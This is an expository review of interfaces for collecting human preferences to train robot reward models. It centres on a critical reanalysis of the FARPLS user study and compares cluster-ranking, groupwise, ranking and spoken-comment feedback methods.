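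Feedback to crowd workers can be more specific when written rules define a mistake. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that splits labelling instructions into separate rules and uses a language model to check answers against them as people work. Labellers accepted and fixed 82 per cent of the errors it flagged. This shows that people act on specific feedback, but some may have accepted a flag because disputing it was more trouble. On an artificial test set, the system scored 0.749 on a scale where 1 means it flags every error and nothing else.

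*HeQ* (2025) collected Hebrew reading-comprehension questions from crowd workers and sent each worker personal comments on their strengths and weaknesses. Most wrote noticeably better questions after several rounds. *HeQ* also disqualified workers who didn't improve. It reports no comparison group that practised without comments, so the gains could partly reflect practice.

For labellers judging by their own taste, a more useful response to a mismatch might be to show the pair again with both answers marked and ask what happened. If the labeller had changed their mind, the interface should keep the later answer. If the runs were too close to call, it should store a tie, and if one answer was a slip, it should delete that answer. This would take a few extra seconds on perhaps one or two of the ten checks.

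Any such message could still encourage people to be consistent for its own sake. One of the developers who graded language-model outputs aimed for consistency even without praise. A labeller who wants to see "careful and thorough" again could settle on an easy rule, such as always choosing the faster arm, and get a perfect score. The message should therefore make clear that changing an answer is fine, and the system should probably suggest a rest only after several mismatches on pairs that weren't close.

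## What the controlled test of the combined interface found

Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS to address complaints from 12 users of a plain interface, then tested it on 42 new people. FARPLS users answered repeated pairs more consistently than users of a plain interface, took 39 per cent longer, and preferred several aspects of the work. It is less clear whether they made better judgements about the robot, partly because FARPLS also changed which pairs people were likely to see twice.

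### How the study worked

The participants were 19 to 40 years old, with an average age of 23, and included students, researchers and engineers. They rated their familiarity with robotics at 2.0 out of 5 on average. The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to each interface, and each person used only one.

Everyone judged runs of the can task from the same pool of 30 trajectories, which gives 435 possible pairs. Each person answered 115 questions, covering 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. The plain interface chose pairs at random, with at least five people judging each pair, and FARPLS chose them using its own ranking. Both interfaces showed the progress bar.

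A host introduced the task and the interface at the start. FARPLS users also heard an explanation of eleven features to look for before they judged their first pair, while the plain-interface group heard the full list only in the interview at the end. A third group, with the plain interface and the same explanation, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the explanation.

After labelling, participants filled in a questionnaire with seven-point scales and took part in an interview. The whole session took 90 to 120 minutes, of which labelling averaged 22 minutes with the plain interface and 31 with FARPLS.

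### Consistency, time, effort and confidence

The 95 per cent intervals in this table are rough estimates based on the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Reported p | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.0046 | 0.00 to +0.20 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | 0.0017 | +190 to +870 s |
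| Cognitive load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 | −1.2 to +0.7 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 | −0.3 to +1.3 |

Lyu and colleagues first ran two-sided tests, which can detect a difference in either direction. Where these were significant, they ran one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and give p values about half as large. The p values for consistency and time match the one-sided tests. The two-sided values are about 0.009 for consistency and 0.003 for time, which is still good evidence that both differences are real. The size of the consistency gain is much less certain, because the interval runs from almost nothing to twice the observed gain.

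FARPLS didn't make everyone consistent. Its users' scores had a standard deviation of 0.16, which is large given their average of 0.89 and the maximum of 1. At least one of them must have scored 0.6 or lower, well below the average for the plain interface. Some of this spread is luck, since each person had ten checks, but chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.10 if everyone in the group had been equally reliable.

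Users took 11.7 seconds per pair with the plain interface and 16.3 with FARPLS, excluding video loading time. Lyu and colleagues expected FARPLS to take longer because its users had charts and keyframes to look at as well as the videos.

### Did the extra information make the work harder?

The test didn't detect a difference in cognitive load ratings (p = 0.44), which is weaker evidence than Lyu and colleagues need for their conclusion that the added features don't affect load. The interval runs from a drop of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.7. With 21 people in each group and ratings this varied, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 points or more on the seven-point scale. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 70 people per group.

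The test measured load with a single question about how mentally challenging it was to compare the videos and specify a preference "in general". That wording probably captures how hard a typical pair was, but not how tiring the session was. FARPLS users worked for almost nine minutes longer, so they may have put in more effort overall even if each pair felt no harder. Many of them found the number of pairs overwhelming and wanted fewer. One suggestion was to add game-like elements and more variety in the scenes.

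Merker and colleagues detected a drop in workload with only 12 people, partly because each person tried every version of their interface. Having the same people use both FARPLS and the plain interface would give a similar advantage, as long as the two sessions used different trajectories.

### The 13 questionnaire items

The questionnaire asked people how far they agreed with 13 statements about the three difficulties from the first study. The p values in the table below are two-sided. For the eight items that Lyu and colleagues called significant, they are double the one-sided values published in the paper.

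| Statement (shortened) | Plain interface | FARPLS | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | | | |
| I can easily establish criteria for comparing | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.049 |
| My criteria cover the new situations in later videos | 3.86 | 5.05 | 0.026 |
| I know which features I use to rank my criteria | 4.81 | 5.57 | 0.117 |
| I know the range of each feature | 4.67 | 5.43 | 0.153 |
| **Details** | | | |
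| I may overlook important details | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.887 |
| My knowledge of the task affects what I notice | 3.81 | 3.43 | 0.490 |
| The system helps me identify important features | 4.10 | 5.76 | 0.001 |
| The system helps me compare the two videos | 4.76 | 5.86 | 0.025 |
| **Experience** | | | |
| The process is easy | 4.71 | 5.33 | 0.364 |
| The process is boring | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.084 |
| I receive encouragement | 3.62 | 4.57 | 0.085 |
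| I receive feedback on my performance | 2.95 | 4.81 | 0.004 |
| The process is rewarding | 3.48 | 4.71 | 0.020 |

The results for boredom and encouragement are weaker than the paper suggests. Their published p values, 0.0419 and 0.0424, are below the usual threshold of 0.05 only because the tests were one-sided. Under the procedure that Lyu and colleagues describe, neither item should have had a one-sided test.

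Thirteen tests also give chance many opportunities. If FARPLS had no effect and the items were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. Only two items pass, and the one about feedback is right on the line when the test is two-sided. (The correction is strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings, passes five items with the published values but the same two with two-sided ones.)

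Those two items are "the system helps me identify important features" and "I receive feedback on my performance". FARPLS has feature charts and performance messages, and the plain interface has neither. The answers show that people noticed these additions, but not that the additions improved their labels.

All 13 average ratings favour FARPLS, so people probably did like it better overall. But people who like a tool tend to rate everything about it more generously, so 13 ratings from the same person are far from 13 separate pieces of evidence. The most interesting of the less certain results is the rise from 3.86 to 5.05 on whether people's criteria covered new situations. Eight of the 12 people in the first study had described difficulty with this, and the order of the pairs was meant to solve it. The charts were meant to show people the range of each feature, and ratings of that item rose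 less, by 0.76. Both intervals are wide, so this doesn't show that the order helped more than the charts.

Ratings of the statement "I may overlook important details" hardly differed between the groups, although reducing oversights was one of the main aims of the design. FARPLS may not have reduced oversights much, or it may have helped people notice more while also making them aware of how much they could miss, so that they felt no more confident that they had caught everything. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. FARPLS users said they had noticed all eleven features, but the host had explained the features and the interface displayed them. A more direct test would be to stage a light knock in some of the videos and check whether each group's choices changed.

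### What FARPLS users thought of its parts

FARPLS users also rated the tool's additions out of 7. They found the extra information relevant (6.14) and helpful for comparing videos (6.05). They mostly didn't find it overwhelming (3.10) or distracting (2.76).

Participants disagreed much more about whether the extra information prevented them from seeing more details in the videos. The average rating was 3.86, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 2.13, the largest for any of these ratings. Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that the information didn't get in the way, but with that much spread, some people must have agreed quite strongly that it did. Others may have misread the statement, which was negative and came after three positive ones. If the charts distracted some people from the videos, they might have missed things that plain-interface users saw.

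Participants rated the order of the pairs highest, giving it 6.24 for helping them become familiar with different situations and 6.24 for helping them see details. They gave the messages about consistency 5.05 for reducing boredom and 5.05 for making the work more rewarding. But participants read a description of each design and its purpose in the questionnaire before rating how helpful it was. A labeller can't easily see a rule for ordering pairs, so participants may have been rating the idea as described, and they had no other order to compare it with.

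### Are labellers overconfident?

The groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of confidence, ease, knowledge of features, knowledge of the features' ranges, or the influence of robotics knowledge. Yet plain-interface users were less consistent, and many said in the interviews that they had missed features. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these users were overconfident, and connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who perform badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did.

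The Dunning-Kruger effect is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for the difference in confidence includes FARPLS users being up to 1.3 points more confident, so their confidence may well have risen along with their consistency. Plain-interface users rated their confidence at 4.81, less than a point above the midpoint, and gave the same answer on 79 per cent of repeats. Because confidence and consistency have no common scale, those two numbers don't show that the confidence was too high. Testing for the effect would also mean checking whether the least consistent individuals overrated themselves the most, but the paper compares only the two groups' averages.

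The researchers could measure overconfidence directly by asking labellers at the end of the session, "We showed you ten pairs twice. On how many did you give the same answer?" A labeller who guessed nine when the true number was seven would be overconfident by two. The researchers could then check whether this gap was larger for the least consistent labellers and whether FARPLS reduced it.

The interviews support the narrower claim that people can overlook features without knowing it. People could still be confident about what they had considered, perhaps rightly.

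De Heuvel and colleagues found that people were more confident in their answers in virtual reality. Each person judged each pair only once per display, so the study can't show whether the more confident answers were also more repeatable.

### Easier repeats for FARPLS users

The gain in consistency may partly reflect which pairs people saw twice. Both systems drew each repeat at random from the pairs the person had already judged. The first check came after 15 new pairs, so it had to repeat one of them. The chance of repeating one of those 15 fell to 15 in 25 at the second check, after 25 pairs, and to 15 in 105 at the tenth. On average, about 35 per cent of the ten checks would repeat one of the first 15 pairs, which made up only 14 per cent of the session.

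The plain group's first 15 pairs were a random sample. FARPLS tends to put distinct pairs first, so its users had easier checks if distinct pairs are easier to judge. To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of all pairs are easy, and that people repeat their answer on 95 per cent of the easy pairs and 63 per cent of the hard ones, whichever interface they use. These numbers are invented, but the two rates average to the plain group's score of 0.79.

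| Order of the pairs | Share of checks on easy pairs | Expected consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0.79 |
| First 15 all easy, the rest mixed | 62% | 0.83 |
| All the easy pairs before all the hard ones | 81% | 0.89 |

A perfect progression from easy to hard would therefore produce the whole difference between the groups. The real order was much more mixed. The first stage, in which FARPLS shows only unseen clusters, lasts for only a few questions, and users described seeing both easy and hard pairs throughout. The middle row is probably closer to what happened, but may still overstate the effect of question order. In that row, the order would account for 0.04 of the 0.10 gain, if people's reliability really varies this much between easy and hard pairs.

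The messages could also raise the score without improving judgement. After the first pop-up, FARPLS users could work out that the system was checking whether their answers matched, while plain-interface users got no such signal. Some FARPLS users may then have watched the videos more carefully, as the designers wanted, but others may have tried to remember their earlier choices.

Repeating the same ten preselected pairs for everyone, after the same number of questions, would remove the problem with the order. The existing data might also help. With 210 checks per group, the researchers could limit the comparison to repeated pairs of similar difficulty, using the distance between the two trajectories as a rough guide to difficulty.

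### Speed against reliability

FARPLS users gave more reliable answers, but plain-interface users could have answered about 160 questions in the time that FARPLS users took to answer 115. To compare the two, we can estimate how much information each group produced per second. If the robot's model starts with both answers equally likely, one answer provides $1 - H(p)$ bits, where $H$ is entropy and $p$ is the probability that a labeller gives their settled answer. The consistency scores imply a $p$ of about 0.88 for the plain interface and 0.94 for FARPLS, so one answer provides 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS. Dividing by the time per pair gives nearly equal rates of 0.040 bits per second for the plain interface and 0.042 for FARPLS.

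This calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that people are equally reliable on every pair, and that they don't remember their earlier answers. It also assumes that the reported time covers all 115 questions, including the repeats. Changing the assumptions changes the result:

| Assumption | Plain interface (bits per second) | FARPLS (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| People are equally reliable on every pair | 0.040 | 0.042 |
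| People are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest, and the robot can't tell which | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| The same, but the robot knows which answers are guesses | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| People are equally reliable on every pair, but 0.04 of the FARPLS score came from easier repeats | 0.040 | 0.036 |

The second row is the most favourable to FARPLS, because a few guesses spread among good answers make all the answers less trustworthy. In the third row, the advantage disappears if the labeller marks guesses with a "can't tell" button, which would be much cheaper to build than FARPLS.

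Whether FARPLS is worth using also depends on whether labelling time or the number of questions is more limited. A company paying people by the hour to label a large pool of videos needs the most bits per second, and FARPLS offers no clear saving there. For someone teaching their own robot with ten questions, bits per answer matter more. If its gain in reliability is real, FARPLS would provide about 44 per cent more information per answer for roughly 46 extra seconds over the ten questions.

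In these figures, a person's settled answer counts as the right one. If the charts help people notice things that matter to them, FARPLS is worth more than the table suggests, because collecting more answers through the plain interface would not correct an oversight that people share. If the charts lead people to give too much weight to whatever is unusual, FARPLS is worth less. The study measured neither effect, so the best argument for FARPLS, that its charts help people notice what matters to them, remains untested.

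Lyu and colleagues also found that the average time per pair fell during the session in both groups, but more steeply for FARPLS users. They conclude that FARPLS users learned faster. But FARPLS users also had more to learn, because they had to get used to the charts and buttons as well as the robot. They may also have got faster by looking at the charts less, which would reduce the effort of using the tool but might also lose its benefit. Records of how often people clicked the keyframe buttons in each part of the session would help to distinguish these explanations.

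The FARPLS curve rises slightly at the end. The researchers think this is because the last pairs were harder, as the design intended, but tiredness would produce the same rise.

### What the study left out

The study can't separate the effects of the four software changes (the charts, keyframes, new order and messages) from one another or from the effect of the host's explanation. Lyu and colleagues suggest testing the components one at a time. Testing every combination of the four software changes would need 16 versions, or 336 people at 21 per version. Comparing the full tool with four versions that each lack one change would need 105 people.

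Lyu and colleagues also didn't train a reward model or a robot on the labels, and they say they had too few participants and too little data to judge quality in this way. The narrow range of trajectories seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the number of answers. Each group judged 2,205 pairs, not counting repeats, which is about three times the 700 answers that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot task. But there were only 30 trajectories, all successful, so a neural network that scores each moment would have learned almost nothing about failure. The researchers might still have fitted a simple reward, with one weight for each of the eleven features, and checked how well it predicted held-out answers.

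In a study of other interfaces, de Heuvel and colleagues went further. They collected 775 answers per display and trained a separate simulated robot on each set, adding the learned reward to a handwritten one for navigation. The average closest distance to the person was 1.33 metres for the robot trained on virtual-reality answers and 1.20 metres for the one trained on overhead-video answers. The robot trained on first-person-video answers took longer routes than either. This suggests that a labelling interface can affect what a robot does, but they trained only one robot per display, so some of the difference could come from chance in the training.

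In the study, people chose the same trajectory in two different displays only 67 to 69 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that preferences can change with the display, but the answers would also match 68 per cent of the time if the display had no effect and people gave their settled answer 80 per cent of the time in each display. Showing some pairs twice in the same display, as FARPLS does, would have shown how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

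Kompatscher and colleagues compared a pairwise interface with a groupwise one, which lets people compare whole groups of clips. Their ten participants, all experienced with reinforcement learning, judged a simulated one-legged hopper by the fixed rule that Christiano and colleagues had given their contractors. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could count mistakes directly. Mistakes made up 12.8 per cent of the preferences from the pairwise interface and 10.8 per cent of those from the groupwise one. (The pairwise figure is close to the 12 per cent implied by the plain group's consistency score in the FARPLS study, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.) The researchers also trained a hopper on each person's answers. The average true reward was 648 with the pairwise interface and 1,043 with the groupwise one, a large difference but not statistically significant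 with ten people.

Researchers can count mistakes when labellers follow a fixed rule, but the rule leaves no room for the labellers' own preferences. The FARPLS participants used their own criteria, so there were no correct answers to check theirs against. In that situation, the most direct test is to train one robot on each group's labels and have new people choose between the two without knowing which group's labels trained which robot.

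FARPLS also hasn't been tested on other tasks or on real robots. Lyu and colleagues expect it to work for other robot-arm tasks if designers redefine the features. For pouring, they suggest that the distance feature could measure from the pouring point to the cup. They leave open how it would handle tasks with several steps or objects, such as kitchen work. Longer videos would contain more keyframes, so the list of buttons could become so long that people stop using it.

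The researchers planned a larger crowdsourced study in which they would train reward models on the labels and then measure whether the robot improved. Neither that study nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

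## Alternatives to comparing one pair at a time

FARPLS changed almost everything on the labelling page, but the question was still which of two videos was better. Other designs change the question so that each answer gives the robot more information. They let people judge whole groups of clips, rank several behaviours, describe what they would change, or rate the robot while working beside it.

### Ranking clusters on a map

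In the usual loop, each answer adds one row to the database. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents CLRVis, a tool in which one decision can add thousands of rows. It shows 2,000 moments from the robot's practice as dots on a map. A method called t-SNE, which draws complicated data in two dimensions, places similar moments close together. Two moments count as similar if the robot looks alike in both and, after the first round of labelling, if the reward model represents them similarly.

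The labeller hovers over a dot to see a picture of the robot at that moment. They draw a lasso around a cluster of moments that seem about equally good, do the same for several more clusters, and type the clusters' order into a text box. The computer then treats every moment in a better cluster as preferred to every moment in a worse one. With $M$ clusters of $S$ moments each, this gives

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,S^2$$

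pairs, so ranking five clusters of 20 produces 4,000. These are worth far less than 4,000 separate answers. Five clusters can have only 120 possible orders, so the order itself holds just under 7 bits of information, though the labeller also tells the robot something by deciding which moments belong together.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on three simulated robots. An arm had to reach a fixed point, a swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to stand on its head. They measured how much labelling time it took with CLRVis to match the best result from pairwise comparisons.

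| Task | Pairwise comparisons | CLRVis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | about 2.5 times |
| Cheetah | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | about 7 times |

The swimmer learned so quickly with either method that the researchers didn't run the longer test.

Most of this feedback was simulated. A program that knew the true reward picked clusters spaced evenly from worst to best, which is easier than finding them by hovering over dots. A person gave feedback for the arm and the swimmer, and the arm learned about as well from the person as from the program. Nobody did this for the cheetah, which had the larger speed-up, because it would have taken too long.

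The researchers estimated the time for CLRVis by timing real people over a few rounds, but assumed 3 seconds for every pairwise answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare moving clips, but the pairs here were single images, which people might judge faster. At 1.5 seconds per answer, the speed-ups would fall to about 1.3 and 3.5. However, the simulated pairwise labeller never made a mistake, which favoured pairwise comparison.

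Because the map shows still images, CLRVis suits only tasks that a person can judge from a single frame. A person can tell from a picture whether a cheetah is upright, but not whether it is doing a backflip or how fast an arm is carrying a can.

### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues extended the idea to video. Their interface uses dynamic time warping, as FARPLS does, to measure how similar two clips are. It then builds a hierarchy by starting with every clip on its own and merging the two closest groups until only one is left. The labeller can therefore pick a small group of nearly identical clips or a larger, looser one. Because one answer will apply to the whole group, the clips in it should have similar true rewards. Over ten sets of clips, the true reward varied less within these groups than within clusters found on a t-SNE map (p = 0.002).

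The hierarchy appears as a radial chart of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring represents one clip, and each segment further out represents a group containing the segments inside it. Clicking on a segment loads its videos into a second view, which shows the two chosen groups. The labeller can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then says which group is closer to the behaviour they want.

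Coloured curves across the middle of the chart join clips that the labeller has already compared, and the colour at each end shows which clip they preferred. Grey curves join clips that the system suggests comparing next. The labeller can follow a suggestion or choose their own groups.

The chart shows people how much behaviour there is to judge and how much of it they have covered, which the plain interface did not. But the chart is abstract, so they still have to open clips to learn what the robot can do. The coloured lines would also interfere with a consistency check, because repeating a pair tests very little if labellers can look up their earlier answer.

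Kompatscher and colleagues left the reward model's predicted scores off the chart so that people would judge by their own preferences. The grey lines show where the system's predictions are uncertain, which can affect what people look at, but not which clip the system predicts is better.

### How the system suggests groups

Like Christiano and colleagues' system, this one looks for clips on which three reward models disagree. It gives two groups $g_1$ and $g_2$ the score

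$$s(g_1, g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{inter}}}{r\,v_{\text{intra}} + \epsilon} \qquad\text{where}\qquad r = \frac{\max(|g_1|, |g_2|)}{\min(|g_1|, |g_2|)}$$

$v_{\text{inter}}$ is the models' average disagreement over all pairs with one clip from each group, and $v_{\text{intra}}$ is the average over pairs within the same group. The ratio $r$ penalises groups of unequal size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system suggests the two groups with the highest score.

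Suppose it is considering these three options (the values are invented):

| Option | Group sizes | $v_{\text{inter}}$ | $v_{\text{intra}}$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1 | 6 |

A ranks above B only because its groups are the same size. C ranks above both because the models agree closely about the clips within each of its groups, even though they disagree only a tenth as much about C as about A or B. The formula can therefore favour groups whose clips the models agree about over the comparisons that the models are most uncertain about.

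### How many pairs to take from one answer

Suppose a labeller prefers a group of six clips to a group of four. CLRVis would record all $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs, while Kompatscher and colleagues record only $\max(4, 6) = 6$. Each clip in the larger group appears in one pair, and each clip in the smaller group appears in at least one. When they tried recording every pair, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers suspect that the reward model was fitting a poor reward too closely.

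A likely reason for recording only $\max(m, n)$ pairs is to limit the weight of each decision. The Bradley-Terry loss counts every recorded pair as separate evidence, so if all 24 pairs from groups of four and six were recorded, a single glance at the two groups would count as much as 24 careful comparisons of individual clips. With two groups of eight, it would count as much as 64. The limit reduces these counts to six and eight.

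Sampling 6 of the 24 pairs at random doesn't make them more accurate. If one of the six preferred clips shows the robot stumbling and is really worse than every clip in the other group, 4 of the 24 pairs will be wrong. On average, 1 of the 6 sampled pairs will be wrong too, which is the same share. The only protection is for the labeller to notice the stumble and remove that clip.

### Simulated labellers

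Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the design with three simulated labellers on six tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. The first labeller compared single pairs suggested by the system, and the second compared suggested groups of up to eight clips. The third chose its own groups instead, spread evenly from bad behaviour to good. The researchers trained five robots per task with each labeller.

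| | Single pairs | Suggested groups | Self-chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded, on average | 400 | 1,209 | 690 |
| Gain in normalised return over single pairs | | 41.3% (p = 0.11) | 69.34% (p = 0.009) |
| Normalised return with the number of preferences fixed | 0.582 | −0.003 | 0.920 |

The researchers calculated the 69.34 per cent after rescaling the results so that the middle half of them ran from 0 to 1. This makes the zero point arbitrary, so the figure doesn't mean that the robots did their tasks 69 per cent better. In the original units, the gains varied widely. The average reward rose from 1,221 to 2,053 for the hopping robot, but only from 762 to 770 for a simple game of moving across a grid.

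When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, self-chosen groups still had the highest average, but their gain over single pairs was not significant (p = 0.078). Suggested groups did significantly worse than single pairs (p = 0.035). So six preferences from one group decision seem to be less useful than six from separate questions. Suggested groups made up for this by producing three times as many preferences.

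Groups chosen by the labeller did better than suggested ones with the same number of preferences, so the choice of groups matters a lot. However, the labeller was simulated and chose groups by looking up their true average reward. A real person would have to estimate this from videos, and may choose less well.

### Ten experts

The ten people who taught the simulated hopper had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning. After 30 minutes of training on the two interfaces, they spent 21 minutes answering with each, in seven rounds of three minutes. The order of the interfaces varied from person to person. The models retrained for about two minutes between rounds. The researchers told people to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time when using the groupwise interface.

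| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded in equal time | | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained hopper | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants recorded more preferences with the groupwise interface. It also produced the better hopper for seven of them, though the researchers don't claim that the difference in average reward is significant.

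The 86.7 per cent figure is based on recorded pairs, not decisions. If a typical answer compared a group of four with a group of six, people made less than a third as many decisions with the groupwise interface as with the pairwise one. They didn't necessarily do less work, because they had to watch more video for each decision.

Participants rated the groupwise interface as more efficient and more useful, but the pairwise one as easier to use. Nine of the ten felt they had more control with groups, and several liked being able to see their earlier answers. But one said it took several rounds to get used to comparing clips in groups. The participant who trained the best hopper, using groups, still called the pairwise interface "less cognitively demanding". The study didn't include a standard workload questionnaire, so it's unclear how much more effort the groupwise interface took.

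On short jobs, the time spent learning the groupwise interface could cancel out the time it saves. Suppose someone needs the full 30 minutes to learn it, needs no time to learn the pairwise one, and then records preferences 86.7 per cent faster. They would catch up with a pairwise labeller after about 65 minutes in total. People who already know the tool would be ahead from the start. Kompatscher and colleagues themselves taught the hopper a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, while Christiano and colleagues needed nearly an hour to give 900 answers for a single backflip.

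The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round and say users should be well trained and attentive. A careless answer about two groups does more damage than one about two clips, because it adds several wrong rows to the data.

### Ranking a few behaviours

A smaller change is to show people three or four behaviours and ask them to rank them. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five people taught a Baxter robot to handle groceries at a checkout, partly by re-ranking the movements it proposed and partly by moving its arm themselves. They averaged three re-rankings and two physical corrections per task, and took about five and a half minutes to get a movement they were satisfied with.

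Three behaviours can come in six orders, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair. That is 0.86 bits per video watched against 0.5. The usual formula, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of three, and then the better of the two that remain:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}}$$

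If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order A, B, C is $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$.

A ranking can't contain a cycle, which makes the answers easier to fit but hides the cycles in some people's preferences. Someone who followed the earlier 3 cm rule for trading speed against edge distance would have to break their cycle somewhere, and the robot would never learn that the cycle existed.

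Dennler and colleagues had people rank three behaviours at a time to test CMA-ES-IG, their method for choosing behaviours that are easy to tell apart and improve over the session. Fourteen students, aged 19 to 32, taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small social robot to gesture happiness, sadness or anger. They clicked on boxes to watch each behaviour and dragged the boxes into order. People in a pilot study had wanted to refer back to behaviours from earlier rounds, so the interface included a "Favorite" box for saving one.

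Each student used three methods of choosing the behaviours, once for each robot. One maximised information gain. Another, CMA-ES, searched around the behaviours the student had ranked highly, without making sure that the ones it chose looked different from one another.

| Measure | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
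| Preference among the three (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain. People rated it as more adaptive than the other two and significantly preferred it to both. The study didn't include a pairwise interface, record how long people took, or measure workload with a standard questionnaire, so it shows which behaviours people like to rank, but not whether ranking is easier than comparing pairs. Each handover lasted nine seconds, so people had to watch for almost half a minute to see all three once before ranking them.

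The interface also had a button that played the behaviour the robot currently predicted the person would like best. Kompatscher and colleagues hid predicted scores to avoid influencing people, whereas this button lets people see whether their teaching is working. Watching the robot's best guess before ranking might lead people to favour it, but the study didn't test for this.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared rankings directly with pairs, but for text and photos rather than robot behaviour. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in October 2026. They recruited 635 people online and kept 360 who passed checks on answering time and other measures. Each person used one of six interfaces to steer a computer towards a good summary of a news article or good colours for a photo.

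Ranking a list took significantly longer per round than choosing between two options, but for summaries the time per item was about the same. For photos, the written results also report no difference per item, but the accompanying statistics show a significant one. People who ranked summaries with ties allowed were more satisfied with the result than people who compared pairs (74 against 64 out of 100). People who couldn't give ties in the summary task pressed "I don't know" more often, which suggests that a ranking needs a tie option as much as a pair does.

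The finding about time may not apply to robots. A person can glance back and forth between several short texts but has to replay a video to check it, and each extra video is one more thing to remember.

### Describing what to change

People can also watch one behaviour and say how they want it to be different. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, the person might tell a robot arm to "move farther from the stove". A network like Tien and colleagues' turns the comment into a direction of change, and adding that direction to the trajectory's position in the network's abstract space gives an imagined, better trajectory. The reward model then learns two things:

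1. The imagined trajectory is better than the one the person saw.
2. It is also better than the ones that other comments would have led to, because the person chose this comment instead of those.

The second lesson makes each comment much more informative, but it is a stronger assumption, because a person who mentions the stove may have been just as bothered by the speed. On held-out examples from two simulated robots, the network matched the comment to the right direction of change 85 and 83 per cent of the time, so about one comment in six would point the robot the wrong way. Even so, in the study with a real robot, people got better results in less time with comments than with pairwise comparisons.

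Speaking may help most when pressing buttons is itself hard work. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms, with an average age of 45. They watched recordings of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, and gave their preferences for its speed, how often it should notify them, and how close it should come. Each person used three methods, in a varied order:

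| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparisons | Judged up to 153 pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 pairs |
| Comments | Watched the task in stages and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. On the NASA Task Load Index, people rated the comments as less demanding than the pairwise comparisons on all six scales. Comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people rated them lower for mental and physical demand and felt they had performed better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments, which the researchers attribute to one person who gave comments immediately after the pairwise session and was already exhausted. The researchers call the reduction in workload significant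 in the paper's summary, but their results include no statistical test.

The test of pairwise comparison was also very harsh. Asking about all 153 pairs would have taken almost two hours at the speed people were working. A sensible system would ask far fewer questions, and Tung and colleagues' method needed only six well-chosen ones per task. The study shows that comparing every pair is exhausting for this group, but a short set of chosen comparisons might have been as easy as the comments. The questionnaire was a stronger alternative to the comments, and it was faster.

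After the session, a language model turned each person's comments into rules. If someone said they felt unsafe with the robot on their left, for example, the rule might be to keep a larger distance when approaching from the side. Another language model checked that the rules were well formed. The participants mostly agreed that their rules were appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. Nobody compared these rules with what the questionnaire or the paired comparisons would have produced, so the study is better evidence of how much effort it takes to give feedback than of how useful the feedback is.

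The rules can also cover only settings that the designers chose in advance, whereas a reward model scores whole movements. People could speak or type, but the researchers didn't test anyone who could do neither. Someone who communicates with an eye-tracker might find it much easier to choose between two buttons than to compose a sentence.

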